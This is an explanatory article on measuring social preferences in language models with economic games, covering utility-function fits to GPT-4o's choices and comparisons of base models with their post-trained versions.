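# Whether fine-tuning gives language models distinct social preferences, and how to test it against a base model

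## What social preferences are and how games measure them

A social preference is a stable weighting of one's own payoff against other people's payoffs, or against a standard such as equality, reciprocity or a moral rule. Economists infer these weightings from choices in short games with money at stake. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this research, Fehr and Charness (2024) formally define a person as having a social preference if her utility (the number that ranks outcomes for her) depends on at least one other player's material payoff as well as her own. Such a person will pay to raise someone else's payoff, or to lower it if she puts a negative weight on it.

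Researchers have begun to test large language models with the same games, and some now train models towards a particular preference. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the choices that two theoretical players would make. *Homo economicus* maximises only her own expected payoff, while *homo moralis* also weighs what she would earn if the other player acted as she does. It is hard to tell whether such training gives a model a different preference or only different answers on the tasks it has practised, because the same answer can have different sources.

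Suppose that two models each receive ten dollars to divide with a stranger, and both give away five. Model A does so because it puts weight on the stranger's payoff, and Model B because it has learned from its training text that the answer to a question about dividing money is "split it evenly". Their choices might differ if the amount the stranger gained for each dollar given up were changed. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the giver and the recipient. Passing a token might mean that the giver lost one point and the recipient gained three, or the reverse. Here is how four kinds of chooser would divide 40 tokens.

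| Tokens passed, out of 40 | Worth 1 point to each | Worth 1 to giver, 3 to recipient | Worth 3 to giver, 1 to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalises the two payoffs | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Maximises the total | any number | 40 | 0 |
| Always passes half the tokens | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Among Andreoni and Miller's students, 22.7% kept everything on every budget, 14.2% always equalised payoffs and 6.2% always gave the tokens to whoever could redeem them for more. The rest fell between these types.

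A model that passes 20 tokens at every price could be Model B, but it could also be maximising the product of the two payoffs. That product is largest when the tokens kept and passed are equal, whatever the price. Describing the same options as final points instead of tokens helps distinguish the two. Where a token is worth one point to the giver and three to the recipient, a product-maximiser would still choose 20 points for herself and 60 for the other person, because the outcomes have not changed. A model that only reproduces "evenly" would probably switch to 30 points each. If a model equalised payoffs at every price and under every wording, its choices would be exactly those of someone with a preference for equality, and calling its behaviour a rule would not help predict them.

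### The motives, and a choice that separates each

Altruism is a positive weight on the other person's payoff, whether that person is richer or poorer. Fehr and Charness report a task in which people chose between 400 each and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other person. Half chose the unequal split, giving up 25 so that the other person got 350 more. A person who dislikes inequality would choose 400 each, since the unequal split leaves her with less money and puts her behind the other person. Reciprocity gives no reason to choose the unequal split either, because the other person hasn't done anything yet.

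Inequality aversion is a dislike of having either less or more than others. A choice between 400 each and 400 for oneself with 750 for the other person distinguishes it from altruism. An altruist picks the second allocation, which costs her nothing, while an inequality-averse person prefers 400 each. In the experiment, 69% let the other person have the 750. Spite would also lead someone to pick 400 each. A further choice in which the person starts ahead separates these two motives, because only the inequality-averse person gives something up. How common inequality aversion is depends heavily on whom researchers recruit. In the studies that Fehr and Charness compare, inequality-averse people make up 7% to 12% of student samples but 23% to 68% of broad population samples, so the human benchmark for a model depends on which sample is used.

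Reciprocity is a response to how the other person has behaved, not only to the payoffs that result. Negative reciprocity means paying to punish unkindness. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, a proposer could offer a split of 8 for herself and 2 for the responder, and the responder could accept it or reject it and leave both with nothing. 44% of responders rejected the 8/2 split when the proposer could have offered 5 each instead, compared with 18% when 8/2 was the only offer she could make. Responders chose between the same payoffs in both cases, so a preference over payoffs alone can't explain the difference.

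Positive reciprocity means paying to reward kindness. To test for it, researchers compare how people respond to help that someone chose to give and to the same help from a random device. In an experiment by Offerman, which Fehr and Charness also review, 75% of responders rewarded deliberate help and 50% rewarded accidental help, while 83.3% retaliated against deliberate harm and 16.7% against accidental harm. The samples were tiny, and only the difference for harm was statistically significant. The evidence that people punish unkindness is much stronger than the evidence that they reward kindness.

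Kantian morality is the least familiar of these motives. van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, define it as evaluating each course of action by the material payoff one would get if the other player chose the same course. In a game where two people choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, each might earn 30 points if both cooperate and 25 if neither does, while a lone defector earns 35 and leaves the cooperator with 5. If one player is certain that the other will defect, cooperating would lower her own payoff by 20 points and raise the other's by only 10, so an altruist defects unless she values the other's points at more than twice her own. Inequality aversion and negative reciprocity also favour defection. A pure Kantian cooperates whatever she expects the other player to do, because she would earn 30 if both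 cooperated and 25 if both defected. A player who divides her weight between her actual payoff and this hypothetical one cooperates with a certain defector only if the hypothetical payoff gets more than 0.8 of the weight.

### The games and what they mix together

Experimenters usually have strangers play these games once and anonymously, which removes reputation and future favours as reasons to be generous, though some other reasons remain.

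In the *dictator game* one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to pass to a recipient, who has no move. People pass on about 20% on average, according to Fehr and Charness. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benevolent Dictators?* that any gift is non-strategic, because the recipient can neither reject it nor give anything back. This rules out strategic motives, but a gift in a single dictator game could still come from altruism, from a dislike of being ahead or from a Kantian concern. Varying the price of giving only partly helps to separate these motives, as van Leeuwen and Alger show. Suppose that either player may end up as dictator and that the experimenter multiplies every gift by *m*. An altruist with weight *b* on the other's payoff and 1 − *b* on her own gives when *bm* exceeds 1 − *b*. A Kantian with weight *k* on the universalised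 payoff gives when *km* exceeds 1. An altruist with *b* = 1/3 and a Kantian with *k* = 1/2 therefore both start giving when the multiplier passes 2, and no dictator game of this form can separate them.

The *social value orientation* measure, which psychologists favour, rests on the same kind of decision. A respondent chooses repeatedly between payoff pairs for herself and another person, and researchers calculate the ratio of the total she gives to the total she keeps. They then class her as altruistic (she raises the other's payoff), cooperative (she raises the joint total) or competitive (she widens the gap in her own favour). The measure has the advantage that beliefs about a partner's move play no part, but Fehr and Charness note that it cannot identify inequality aversion. Someone who gives when ahead and takes away when behind can have the same ratio as someone who is mildly generous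 throughout.

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum. If the responder accepts, the division stands; if she rejects it, both get nothing. The responder's decision is informative because rejecting a positive offer always costs her money, though a rejection can reflect inequality aversion, negative reciprocity or both. The proposer's offer is harder to interpret, since she may be motivated by both fairness and fear of rejection. In a small version that Lu and colleagues take from van Leeuwen and Alger, the proposer offers either 50 each or 80 for herself and 20 for the responder, and a rejection leaves both with 10. A wholly selfish proposer offers the even split whenever she thinks the 80/20 offer has less than a 57% chance of being accepted. Fear of rejection probably doesn't fully explain people's offers. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based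 to language-based preferences*, cite findings that proposers tend to offer more than they think they need to.

This game seems to separate Kantians from altruists less clearly than Lu and colleagues suggest. They argue that a Kantian proposer would make the unequal offer and an altruist the equal one. But both divisions add up to 100, so an altruist who expects the responder to accept, and for whom each extra point is worth as much as the last, also prefers 80/20 unless she cares more about the responder's points than her own.

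In the *trust game*, the first player decides how much money, if any, to send to the second, the experimenter increases that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. The first player may send money out of generosity or as an investment. In a small version of the game, both players get 30 if the first doesn't invest. If she does, each gets 50 if her partner gives back, but she gets 20 and her partner 80 if the partner keeps the gain. A selfish player invests if she thinks the chance of a return is above one third. An altruist who values each of her partner's points half as much as her own invests even if she is sure of getting nothing back. A selfish player who expects a return and an altruist who expects none therefore make the same choice. A control can help separate these motives by measuring how much the first player still sends when her partner receives the same multiplied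 amount but cannot return any of it.

In the *sequential prisoner's dilemma*, two players each cooperate or defect, and the second sees the first's move before choosing. A player earns most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and least by cooperating against a defector. The first mover has to guess the reply, so her choice is ambiguous in the same way as an investment in the trust game. The second mover doesn't have to guess, but if she copies the first move, reciprocity and inequality aversion explain her choice equally well, because copying always gives both players equal payoffs. Letting a random device make the first move would distinguish the two motives, since inequality aversion predicts the same replies whether a person or a device made that move.

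In the *public goods game*, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. A player with endowment *e* who contributes *c* ends up with *e* − *c* + *r* × (total contributions), where *r* is below 1 but above 1 divided by the number of players. With four players, ten dollars each and *r* = 0.5, a dollar in the pool returns 50 cents to the contributor and two dollars to the group as a whole. Everyone ends up with 20 dollars if all contribute fully and 10 if nobody does, yet each player gains by contributing less. This game confounds more motives than the other four, because a contribution can express altruism, concern for the total, a Kantian concern, or a dislike of inequality combined with a belief that the others will contribute.

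### Preference, belief, rule and stated norm

A player's preferences are one cause of her behaviour in a game. Fehr and Charness describe a market version of the ultimatum game in which two responders compete for a single offer. Responders who strongly dislike inequality might each reject any offer under 40% when alone with a proposer. But if the proposer in the market version offers 3% and each responder expects the other to accept, both accept, because rejecting would not prevent the unequal outcome. Their behaviour looks selfish even though their preferences have not changed. This is why van Leeuwen and Alger ask each participant what she expects the other player to do before they estimate anything from her choices.

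People also follow fixed rules, which tie an action to a type of situation regardless of the payoffs. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov in which participants walked an on-screen figure past five red traffic lights and lost money for every second they waited. Those who waited longer also gave more in the dictator and public goods games, so some apparent generosity may be a readiness to do what the situation seems to require. In a study by List, about 70% of dictators gave something when they could only give or keep. When they could also take a dollar from the recipient, the most common choice became giving nothing, even though only 20% took the dollar. Every earlier option was still available, so a preference over payoffs alone would not have produced that shift.

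Checking choices for consistency is a good way to detect random choices, but it will not expose a fixed rule such as always passing exactly half the tokens, which satisfies the test perfectly. Andreoni and Miller tested whether any student's choices contradicted one another, for example by favouring one allocation over another on one budget and reversing the ranking on the next. Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves, three of them badly, whereas about 78% of simulated random choosers failed the same test on eight budgets.

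People's moral judgments can differ from their choices. In studies that Capraro and colleagues review, 81% of participants called cooperation the morally right choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and 92% of ultimatum proposers said the same of offering half. Dictators also rated an even split as the most socially appropriate choice, yet dictators on average give far less than half. A model's ability to state a fairness norm is therefore weak evidence of how it will choose when being fair lowers its own payoff.

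### What "preference" can mean for a language model

Paying human players according to their choices is meant to make them reveal their real preferences. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) explain in *Economic Games* that a participant who wants to look more generous than she is must give up money to do so. This argument doesn't apply to a language model, which earns nothing. The dollars or points are words in a prompt, and the model loses nothing that anyone has identified by forgoing them. In this respect, a model's move in a game is more like a questionnaire answer than a choice with real money at stake.

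In game theory, a utility function is only a numerical ranking of outcomes and implies no particular psychology. Lu and colleagues likewise treat the utility parameters they fit to GPT-4o's choices as "a compact summary" of behaviour without direct psychological meaning. In this limited sense, a model's preference is a short description, perhaps two or three weights, that predicts its choices, including choices on tasks not used to fit the weights and under changed wording. Saying that a model has such a preference does not imply that it has feelings, and the claim would be false if the description that fits one game failed on the next.

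Such regularities might arise at different stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to answer as an assistant. Post-training, which covers everything after that, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference optimisation follows. People or an automated scorer compare answers, and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict the raters' judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. The "preferences" in these names are the raters'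 preferences among answers, and a model can learn to satisfy them without acquiring any stable weighting of payoffs.

Raters' approval could still tilt a model towards answers that sound fair. A rater who compares two answers about dividing ten dollars has no money at stake. Her position is much like that of someone asked by a researcher what division is right, and people asked that overwhelmingly say half. Einwiller and colleagues list "over-reliance on fairness as a safe or normative answer" among the possible causes when models divide money evenly, alongside biases in training and the absence of any self-interest. This explanation is a conjecture that does not rest on measurements of raters. Pretraining text is also full of advice to share equally, so models may split money evenly without any influence from raters.

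## How rational and moral utility functions are fitted to a model's choices

To measure how much a player cares about fairness or morality, economists write a utility function with unknown weights and find those that best predict the player's choices. Lu and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, using a function that van Leeuwen and Alger had designed for people. In van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, 136 participants at Tilburg University each played 18 games for money, six versions each of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. They chose a move for both roles in every game and stated what they expected other participants to do.

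### The utility function

The function ranks whole strategies. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a strategy *x* has three parts: whether the player cooperates when she moves first, whether she cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and whether she cooperates after the other has defected. Her belief *ŷ* is a matching list of probabilities for the other player. Each player knows that she is equally likely to move first or second, so the value of a strategy is an average over both roles. Its utility is

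*u*(*x*, *ŷ*) = (1 − κ) · *M*(*x*, *ŷ*) + κ · *M*(*x*, *x*) − α · *Behind*(*x*, *ŷ*) − β · *Ahead*(*x*, *ŷ*)

where

*M*(*x*, *ŷ*) = Σ η(*x*, *ŷ*, ζ) · π<sub>own</sub>(ζ)

Here ζ is one complete way the game could unfold, η is its probability and π<sub>own</sub> is the player's own payoff. *M*(*x*, *ŷ*) is therefore the number of points she expects to earn if the other player behaves as she believes. *Behind* and *Ahead* are the same kind of sum, but *Behind* replaces her payoff with the number of points by which she trails the other player, or zero if she doesn't trail, and *Ahead* replaces it with the number by which she leads, or zero if she doesn't lead.

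The weight α measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and β measures guilt, the dislike of being ahead. Either can be negative, and a player with a negative β enjoys being ahead. κ is the weight on the Kantian term *M*(*x*, *x*), which is what the player would earn against a copy of herself. This term does not depend on her beliefs about the real opponent.

Setting all three weights to zero leaves only *M*(*x*, *ŷ*), the utility function of *homo economicus*. Setting α and β to zero and κ above zero gives *homo moralis*. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced this type in 2013, in a theoretical model where natural selection favours this mixture of self-interest and Kantian concern. The function also covers altruism and inequality aversion. If α = −β, it reduces to a weight of β on the other player's points and 1 − β on one's own. If κ is zero and α is at least as large as a positive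 β, it becomes Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model of inequality aversion.

### A prisoner's dilemma worked through

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 90 by defecting against a cooperator (*T*), 75 if both cooperate (*R*), 30 if both defect (*P*) and 10 by cooperating with a defector (*S*). In this example, she believes that the other player cooperates with probability 0.33 when moving first, 0.28 after she cooperates and 0.11 after she defects. These are the average beliefs that van Leeuwen and Alger's participants stated across the six prisoner's dilemmas.

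If she moves first and cooperates, she expects 0.28 × 75 + 0.72 × 10 = 28.2 points. If she defects, she expects 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 30 = 36.6. When she moves second, she expects 0.33 × 90 + 0.67 × 30 = 49.8 from always defecting and 0.33 × 75 + 0.67 × 30 = 44.9 from copying the first move. Averaged over the two roles, always defecting earns 43.2 points and conditional cooperation (cooperating when first and copying the other player's move when second) earns 36.5.

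| Strategy | Points she expects | Points against a copy of herself | Lead she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43.2 | 30 | 17.6 |
| Defect first, copy when second | 40.7 | 30 | 4.4 |
| Cooperate first, defect when second | 39.0 | 50 | 13.2 |
| Conditional cooperation | 36.5 | 75 | 0 |

The other four strategies cooperate after a defection, and none is the sole best choice for any player considered here.

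*Homo economicus* always defects. For *homo moralis*, always defecting has a utility of 43.2 − 13.2κ and conditional cooperation has a utility of 36.5 + 38.5κ, where κ is the Kantian weight, so conditional cooperation becomes the best strategy once κ passes about 0.13. A fairly small κ is enough because the two strategies' payoffs are so far apart when everyone plays the same strategy.

Defecting against a cooperator gains the player 15 points and puts her 80 points ahead, so she stops doing it when her guilt parameter β passes 15/80, or about 0.19. She still defects when she moves first, because she expects the other player to defect in reply 89% of the time, which leaves them level. Guilt alone leads her to cooperate as first mover only when β reaches about 0.95. Given these pessimistic beliefs, a player who defects when moving first and copies the other player when moving second looks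 motivated by guilt, while one who cooperates in both roles looks Kantian.

The result depends heavily on the beliefs. In this game, 40% of van Leeuwen and Alger's participants returned cooperation and 1% cooperated after a defection. A selfish player who knew those rates would cooperate first, expecting 36 points from doing so and 30.6 from defecting. GPT-4o's stated beliefs were higher, at 69% and 31%. A selfish player with those beliefs would expect 54.9 points from cooperating first and 48.6 from defecting. Given these beliefs, self-interest alone could explain why GPT-4o cooperated first in 98% of its answers to this game, but not why it returned cooperation every time.

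### From choices to estimated weights

Nobody follows a utility function perfectly, so the method also needs a rule that allows for mistakes and for motives outside the function. van Leeuwen and Alger use the logit rule, under which the probability of choosing strategy *x* is

*p*(*x*) = exp(*u*(*x*, *ŷ*)/λ) ÷ Σ exp(*u*(*x′*, *ŷ*)/λ)

with the sum running over every available strategy *x′*. The noise parameter λ has the same units as the payoffs. If one strategy is worth λ points more than another, the player is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. As λ approaches zero she almost always picks the best strategy, and as λ grows her choices become random.

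For any values of α, β, κ and λ, this rule gives a probability for each choice a player made. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole set of choices, and a computer searches for the values that maximize it. Van Leeuwen and Alger do this separately for each participant. They also fit a single set of weights to everyone's choices together, as if one person had made them all, which economists call a representative-agent fit.

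Lu and colleagues use only the pooled version. They ran 50 sessions of the same 18 games with GPT-4o, putting each game in a fresh conversation so that the model had no record of its earlier answers. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities over words unchanged. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o give its strategy and beliefs in a fixed format, and used the stated beliefs in the fit.

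Relying on stated beliefs is less secure for a model than for people. van Leeuwen and Alger paid participants for accurate beliefs, and people's beliefs tended to resemble their own behaviour. GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of its prisoner's dilemma answers but estimated only a 67% chance that others would. If its stated beliefs have little to do with how it produces its moves, using them will distort the estimated weights. The human estimates also depend on which beliefs are used. When van Leeuwen and Alger replaced stated beliefs with the true frequencies of play, some participants first classified as indifferent to being ahead were reclassified as enjoying it.

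### How to compare specifications

Fitting a utility function always produces weights, even when the function describes the player poorly. Researchers test whether a motive belongs in the function by comparing versions with and without it.

If one utility function is a special case of another, as *homo economicus* is of *homo moralis*, researchers can compare them with a likelihood-ratio test. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and it is compared with the improvement that useless extra parameters would produce by chance. For example, adding two weights for reciprocity to the pooled human fit raises the log-likelihood from −2441.1 to −2433.5. This gives a statistic of 15.2, above the 5% cut-off of 6.0 for two extra parameters. However, the calculation treats every choice as independent, which overstates the evidence for the extra weights because each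 person made 18 choices.

Information criteria can also compare two versions when neither is a special case of the other, as with pure altruism and pure *homo moralis*. They combine the same log-likelihood with a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better, is −2 ln *L* + *d* ln *n*, where *L* is the likelihood, *d* the number of parameters and *n* the number of observations.

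When van Leeuwen and Alger applied the BIC to individuals, they left out 24 of the 136 participants because their estimated weights were implausibly large. Pure self-interest best described 21 of the remaining 112, and pure *homo moralis* best described five. The best version included guilt for 77 people and the Kantian weight for 21. Self-interest may have an advantage in this comparison, because 18 choices per person are often too few to justify extra parameters.

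Predicting strategies in held-out games is a harder test, and the most useful one here. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each person's weights from 17 of the 18 games and predicted that person's strategy in the remaining one, repeating this for each game. Random guessing would be right 20.8% of the time. Assuming self-interest was right 48.8% of the time, including envy and guilt raised this to 55.2%, and adding the Kantian weight raised it only to 55.5%. Envy and guilt combined with reciprocity did best, at 59.1%. The Kantian weight clearly improves the fit to choices used in the estimation, but in these tests it hardly helps to predict new ones. In an earlier draft, which assumed that people were averse to risk, the Kantian weight contributed more to prediction.

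Lu and colleagues estimate the full function for GPT-4o with all the weights free, but do not fit *homo economicus* and *homo moralis* separately to see which predicts its choices better. Their estimate of κ is nearly four standard errors above zero, which is evidence against κ = 0 if the rest of the function is right. The standard errors come from resampling GPT-4o's answers and shrink as researchers sample more. They do not measure whether another function, or a simple rule, would predict the model's choices better.

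### Untuned GPT-4o compared with people

The table shows the weights for GPT-4o before any further training, alongside three sets of weights fitted to human choices. The last two columns come from a fit in which van Leeuwen and Alger allowed for two types of person with different weights.

| | GPT-4o | People, one pooled fit | First type, 62% of people | Second type, 38% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
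| α (envy) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| β (guilt) | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| κ (Kantian) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| λ (noise) | 1.77 | 7.19 | 8.44 | 3.96 |

Taken literally, GPT-4o's fitted parameters imply a strong aversion to being ahead (guilt) and very little aversion to being behind (envy). Fehr and Schmidt's definition of inequality aversion requires envy to be at least as strong as guilt, a condition that neither GPT-4o's fit nor the pooled human fit meets.

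GPT-4o's estimated guilt weight, β, is 0.61. Leaving the Kantian term aside, a second mover returns cooperation or trust when β is larger than (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*). This threshold ranges from 0.08 to 0.56 across the 12 prisoner's dilemmas and trust games, and GPT-4o returned cooperation or trust in at least 86% of its answers in each game. Any guilt weight well above 0.56 would predict that pattern. The estimate is not higher mainly because GPT-4o occasionally did something else, so a small number of answers determines whether it is 0.6 or, say, 0.8.

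The ultimatum offers add very little information. GPT-4o proposed an even split 96% of the time, but it stated fairly low chances that an uneven offer would be accepted. Given those chances, the even split is the selfish choice in three of the six games, and in the other three the uneven offer would gain fewer than three points on average.

A rule that ignores payoffs does almost as well. The rule is to cooperate unless the other player has defected, always split money evenly and accept every offer. Averaged over the games of each type, it would match between 92% and 98% of GPT-4o's answers at every decision point. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be following a rule of this kind, since its cooperation hardly changes with the payoffs. The clearest exception is its response to an offer of 15 points out of 100, which it accepted 54% of the time, compared with 96% for an offer of 20.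 The payoffs did affect its answers there, which is probably much of the reason the fit contains any envy.

The estimation finds the weights that best fit the model's choices, even when no setting of the weights is the real source of those choices. Lu and colleagues therefore call the estimates "pseudo-true values". They did not test whether the weights for the untuned model also predict its answers to games with different payoffs.

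The human benchmark is also uncertain, because its pooled guilt weight of 0.24 assumes that people are indifferent to risk. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed instead that each extra point matters less the more points a person already has, the model fitted the data better, the guilt weight fell to −0.01 and the Kantian weight doubled to 0.20. An even offer in the ultimatum game is both fair and safe, so if the utility function leaves out caution, offers made out of caution can raise the estimated guilt weight. GPT-4o's estimate may have the same problem, because Lu and colleagues also assumed indifference to risk.

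*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) also found strong inequality aversion in language models. It fitted Fehr and Schmidt's function to the choices of open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Most of these models divided money close to evenly in dictator-style games. Their estimated inequality aversion was higher than is usual in human experiments, and higher than Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) reported for earlier models. Cook and colleagues caution that recent models often recognise well-known games and refer to the economics literature in their written reasoning. Estimates of a model's preferences may therefore partly reflect what it has learned about the right answer to a textbook problem.

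An even split in an ordinary dictator game sets only a lower bound on the giver's guilt parameter, β. Each dollar she passes costs her one dollar and reduces her lead by two, so under Fehr and Schmidt's function she passes half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Players with β = 0.55 and β = 0.9 therefore both give exactly half. Envy has no effect unless the giver passes more than half. Varying what each token is worth to the giver and the recipient would narrow the estimate. For instance, if each token were worth three points to the giver and one to the recipient, she would equalise payoffs only if β were above 0.75.

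### Where the estimates can mislead

The Kantian weight, κ, is hard to estimate when a player expects others to behave much as she does. Her own strategy then earns about as much against the opponent she expects as against a copy of herself, so changing κ hardly affects that strategy's value. Lu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why κ was estimated at 0.17 in a version of GPT-4o they had trained to be selfish, when it should have been zero. In principle κ can still be estimated, because it also affects the value of the strategies she rejects.

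The more serious difficulty is that guilt can often explain the same choices. In the worked example, conditional cooperation requires either κ of 0.13 or β of 0.95. With the more optimistic beliefs that GPT-4o stated for that game, it requires either κ of about 0.15 or β of about 0.19. A player who is confident that others will cooperate is already willing to cooperate when she moves first. She only needs a motive not to exploit cooperators when she moves second, and either κ or β can provide one.

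Some of the other games distinguish guilt from the Kantian term. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 45 points each, while exploitation earns 90 for one player and 10 for the other. Since a player is equally likely to be on either side, the universalised value of exploitation is 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation, so the Kantian term does not favour returning cooperation. GPT-4o still returned it in 90% of its answers, which probably helps explain why the fit attributes its behaviour to guilt.

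van Leeuwen and Alger describe another way to detect a Kantian motive. Suppose a trust-game player is sure that her partner would keep everything. Raising the payoff for mutual trust from 50 to 70 shouldn't affect whether she invests if she cares only about the outcomes she expects, because she never expects to receive that payoff. It can make a Kantian switch to investing, provided that she would have given money back in her partner's place. GPT-4o's stated beliefs were never that pessimistic, so researchers would have to tell it how the partner will behave in order to run this test.

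Pooling a model's answers can also hide two distinct patterns of choice. Suppose a model gives nothing in half of its dictator-game answers and 50 out of 100 in the other half. The average gift is 25, which looks moderately fair. If gifts can be 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, a representative-agent fit gives β = 0.5, where the player is indifferent among all six. The fit then predicts that each gift is equally common, although the model never gave 10, 20, 30 or 40. Two sets of weights, one with low guilt and one with high guilt, would describe the answers almost perfectly.

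In the human data, allowing for two types raised the log-likelihood from −2441.1 to −2254.4, a far bigger improvement than any single motive added to the pooled fit. The second type chose to defect in every position in 84% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 40% for the first type, so the pooled guilt weight of 0.24 describes neither group well. In the held-out games, the representative-agent fits were right at most 48.8% of the time, no better than assuming self-interest. The two-type fits that included motives beyond self-interest reached 53% to 54%.

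Adding types makes it easier to fit the data but can leave it unclear which type each person belongs to, so choosing the number of types needs its own criteria. Van Leeuwen and Alger use two criteria, both of which penalise a solution in which many people could plausibly belong to more than one type. One criterion favours two types and the other favours three.

The same procedure is hard to apply to GPT-4o. A person brings the same preferences to all 18 games, so her choices together show which type she belongs to. Lu and colleagues' sessions are batches of separate conversations, so an answer in one game isn't linked to an answer in the next. Changing the payoffs in small steps can still help show whether the answers are a mix of different kinds. If the 54% acceptance of the 15-point offer came from two very different kinds of answer, acceptance should stay near half over a range of offers.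 It rose to 96% at 20 points, which looks more like a single threshold close to 15.

Finally, lower noise can look like a stronger preference. For a selfish player in the worked example, always defecting is worth 6.7 points more than conditional cooperation. If those were her only two options, she would choose always defecting 72% of the time at the human noise level of 7.19 and 98% of the time at GPT-4o's level of 1.77. With all eight strategies available, she would choose it 27% and 72% of the time, respectively. Her weights are the same at both noise levels, so two players can choose a strategy at different rates without valuing it differently.

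The noise levels are not quite comparable, because part of the human figure reflects disagreement among 112 people, while GPT-4o's answers all come from one model. The noise levels also depend on the scale of the utilities. Lu and colleagues note that leaving out the one-half chance of each role does not affect the choice of strategy, but it doubles every utility and therefore the λ that fits the same choices.

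Researchers can separate a preference from noise by varying the payoffs and finding where a player's choice changes. With the beliefs in the worked example and no Kantian weight, a player with β = 0.61 and λ = 1.77 returns cooperation 96% of the time, and so does a player with β = 0.24 and λ = 0.22. If the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection are lowered to 45 and 15, exploiting a cooperator gains 45 points instead of 15. The first player then still returns cooperation about 59% of the time, while the second almost never does.

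## Comparing pretrained models with their post-trained versions

The weights that Lu and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o can't show whether its even splits came from pretraining or post-training. Answering that requires comparing the model before and after post-training, but OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o. Researchers have therefore turned to open-weight models, whose developers often publish the base model along with checkpoints saved at later stages of training.

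### What a base model can be asked

A base model only continues text. Given "You have ten dollars to divide with a stranger. How much do you give?", it might add a second exam question, begin a story about a miser, or carry on as the methods section of an economics paper. The continuation may not include a choice. If it does, the choice is that of the character the text seems to describe. A small change of wording can suggest a different character and so change the amount given, even though the model is the same.

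One remedy is a prompt that leaves little to write except a decision. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) ended their prompts with an unfinished record in JSON, a standard data format, that stopped where the decision belongs. Base models then put about 90% of their probability on the permitted answers, compared with below 10% when the prompts had looser endings.

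Shapira and colleagues read the answer from the model's probabilities without generating any text. They divided the probability of each permitted word by the total for all the permitted words. The result can mislead when that total is small. For example, if a base model gives "accept" 6%, "reject" 2% and other words the remaining 92%, the calculation gives a 75% chance of acceptance, even though the model would produce a permitted word only 8% of the time. To avoid this, they dropped any pair of models in which either one put less than 80% of its probability on permitted words.

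The alternative is to let the model write an answer and count what it chooses over many attempts. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) had each model write a short rationale and then pick an action label. This is closer to how people use models, and it lets the written reasoning affect the choice, but the sampling settings can exaggerate changes in what the model chooses. *COOPSHIFT* used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely words that together held 80% of the probability. If two labels are the only candidates and the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the model will always pick a label that holds more than about 73% of its probability. A fall in a label's probability from 75% to 25% would then appear as a fall from 100% to zero, although variation in the rationales restores some of the randomness.

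Post-trained models normally receive their prompts in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Most base models have had little or no training on these markers. A difference between the two versions' answers might therefore come from the format if each is prompted in its familiar one, but using the same format for both means that at least one is working in an unfamiliar format. The safest approach is to test both versions in each format and check whether the result holds in every combination.

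Researchers also have to decide whether the model should play the game or predict what a person would do in it. A model could correctly predict that an insulted responder will reject 20 points out of 100, and still accept the 20 points when it plays. The two tasks are hard to separate for a base model, because in both it is continuing a text about somebody's decision.

### Which version predicts people better

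Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games. Some people bargained over a sum that lost value every round or haggled over a price. Others decided whether to believe a seller's claims about a product. The rest played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but favour different outcomes. Their opponents were all language models or strategies derived from one, but the players did not know this for certain.

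The version whose probabilities correlated more closely with the human decisions won each comparison. Shapira and colleagues excluded cases in which neither version reached a correlation of 0.3 and cases with too little probability on the permitted words, which left 235 of 480 possible comparisons. They later ran the same comparison on one-shot games in which two players each had two options, and on choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent.

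| Human decisions to predict | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-option games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

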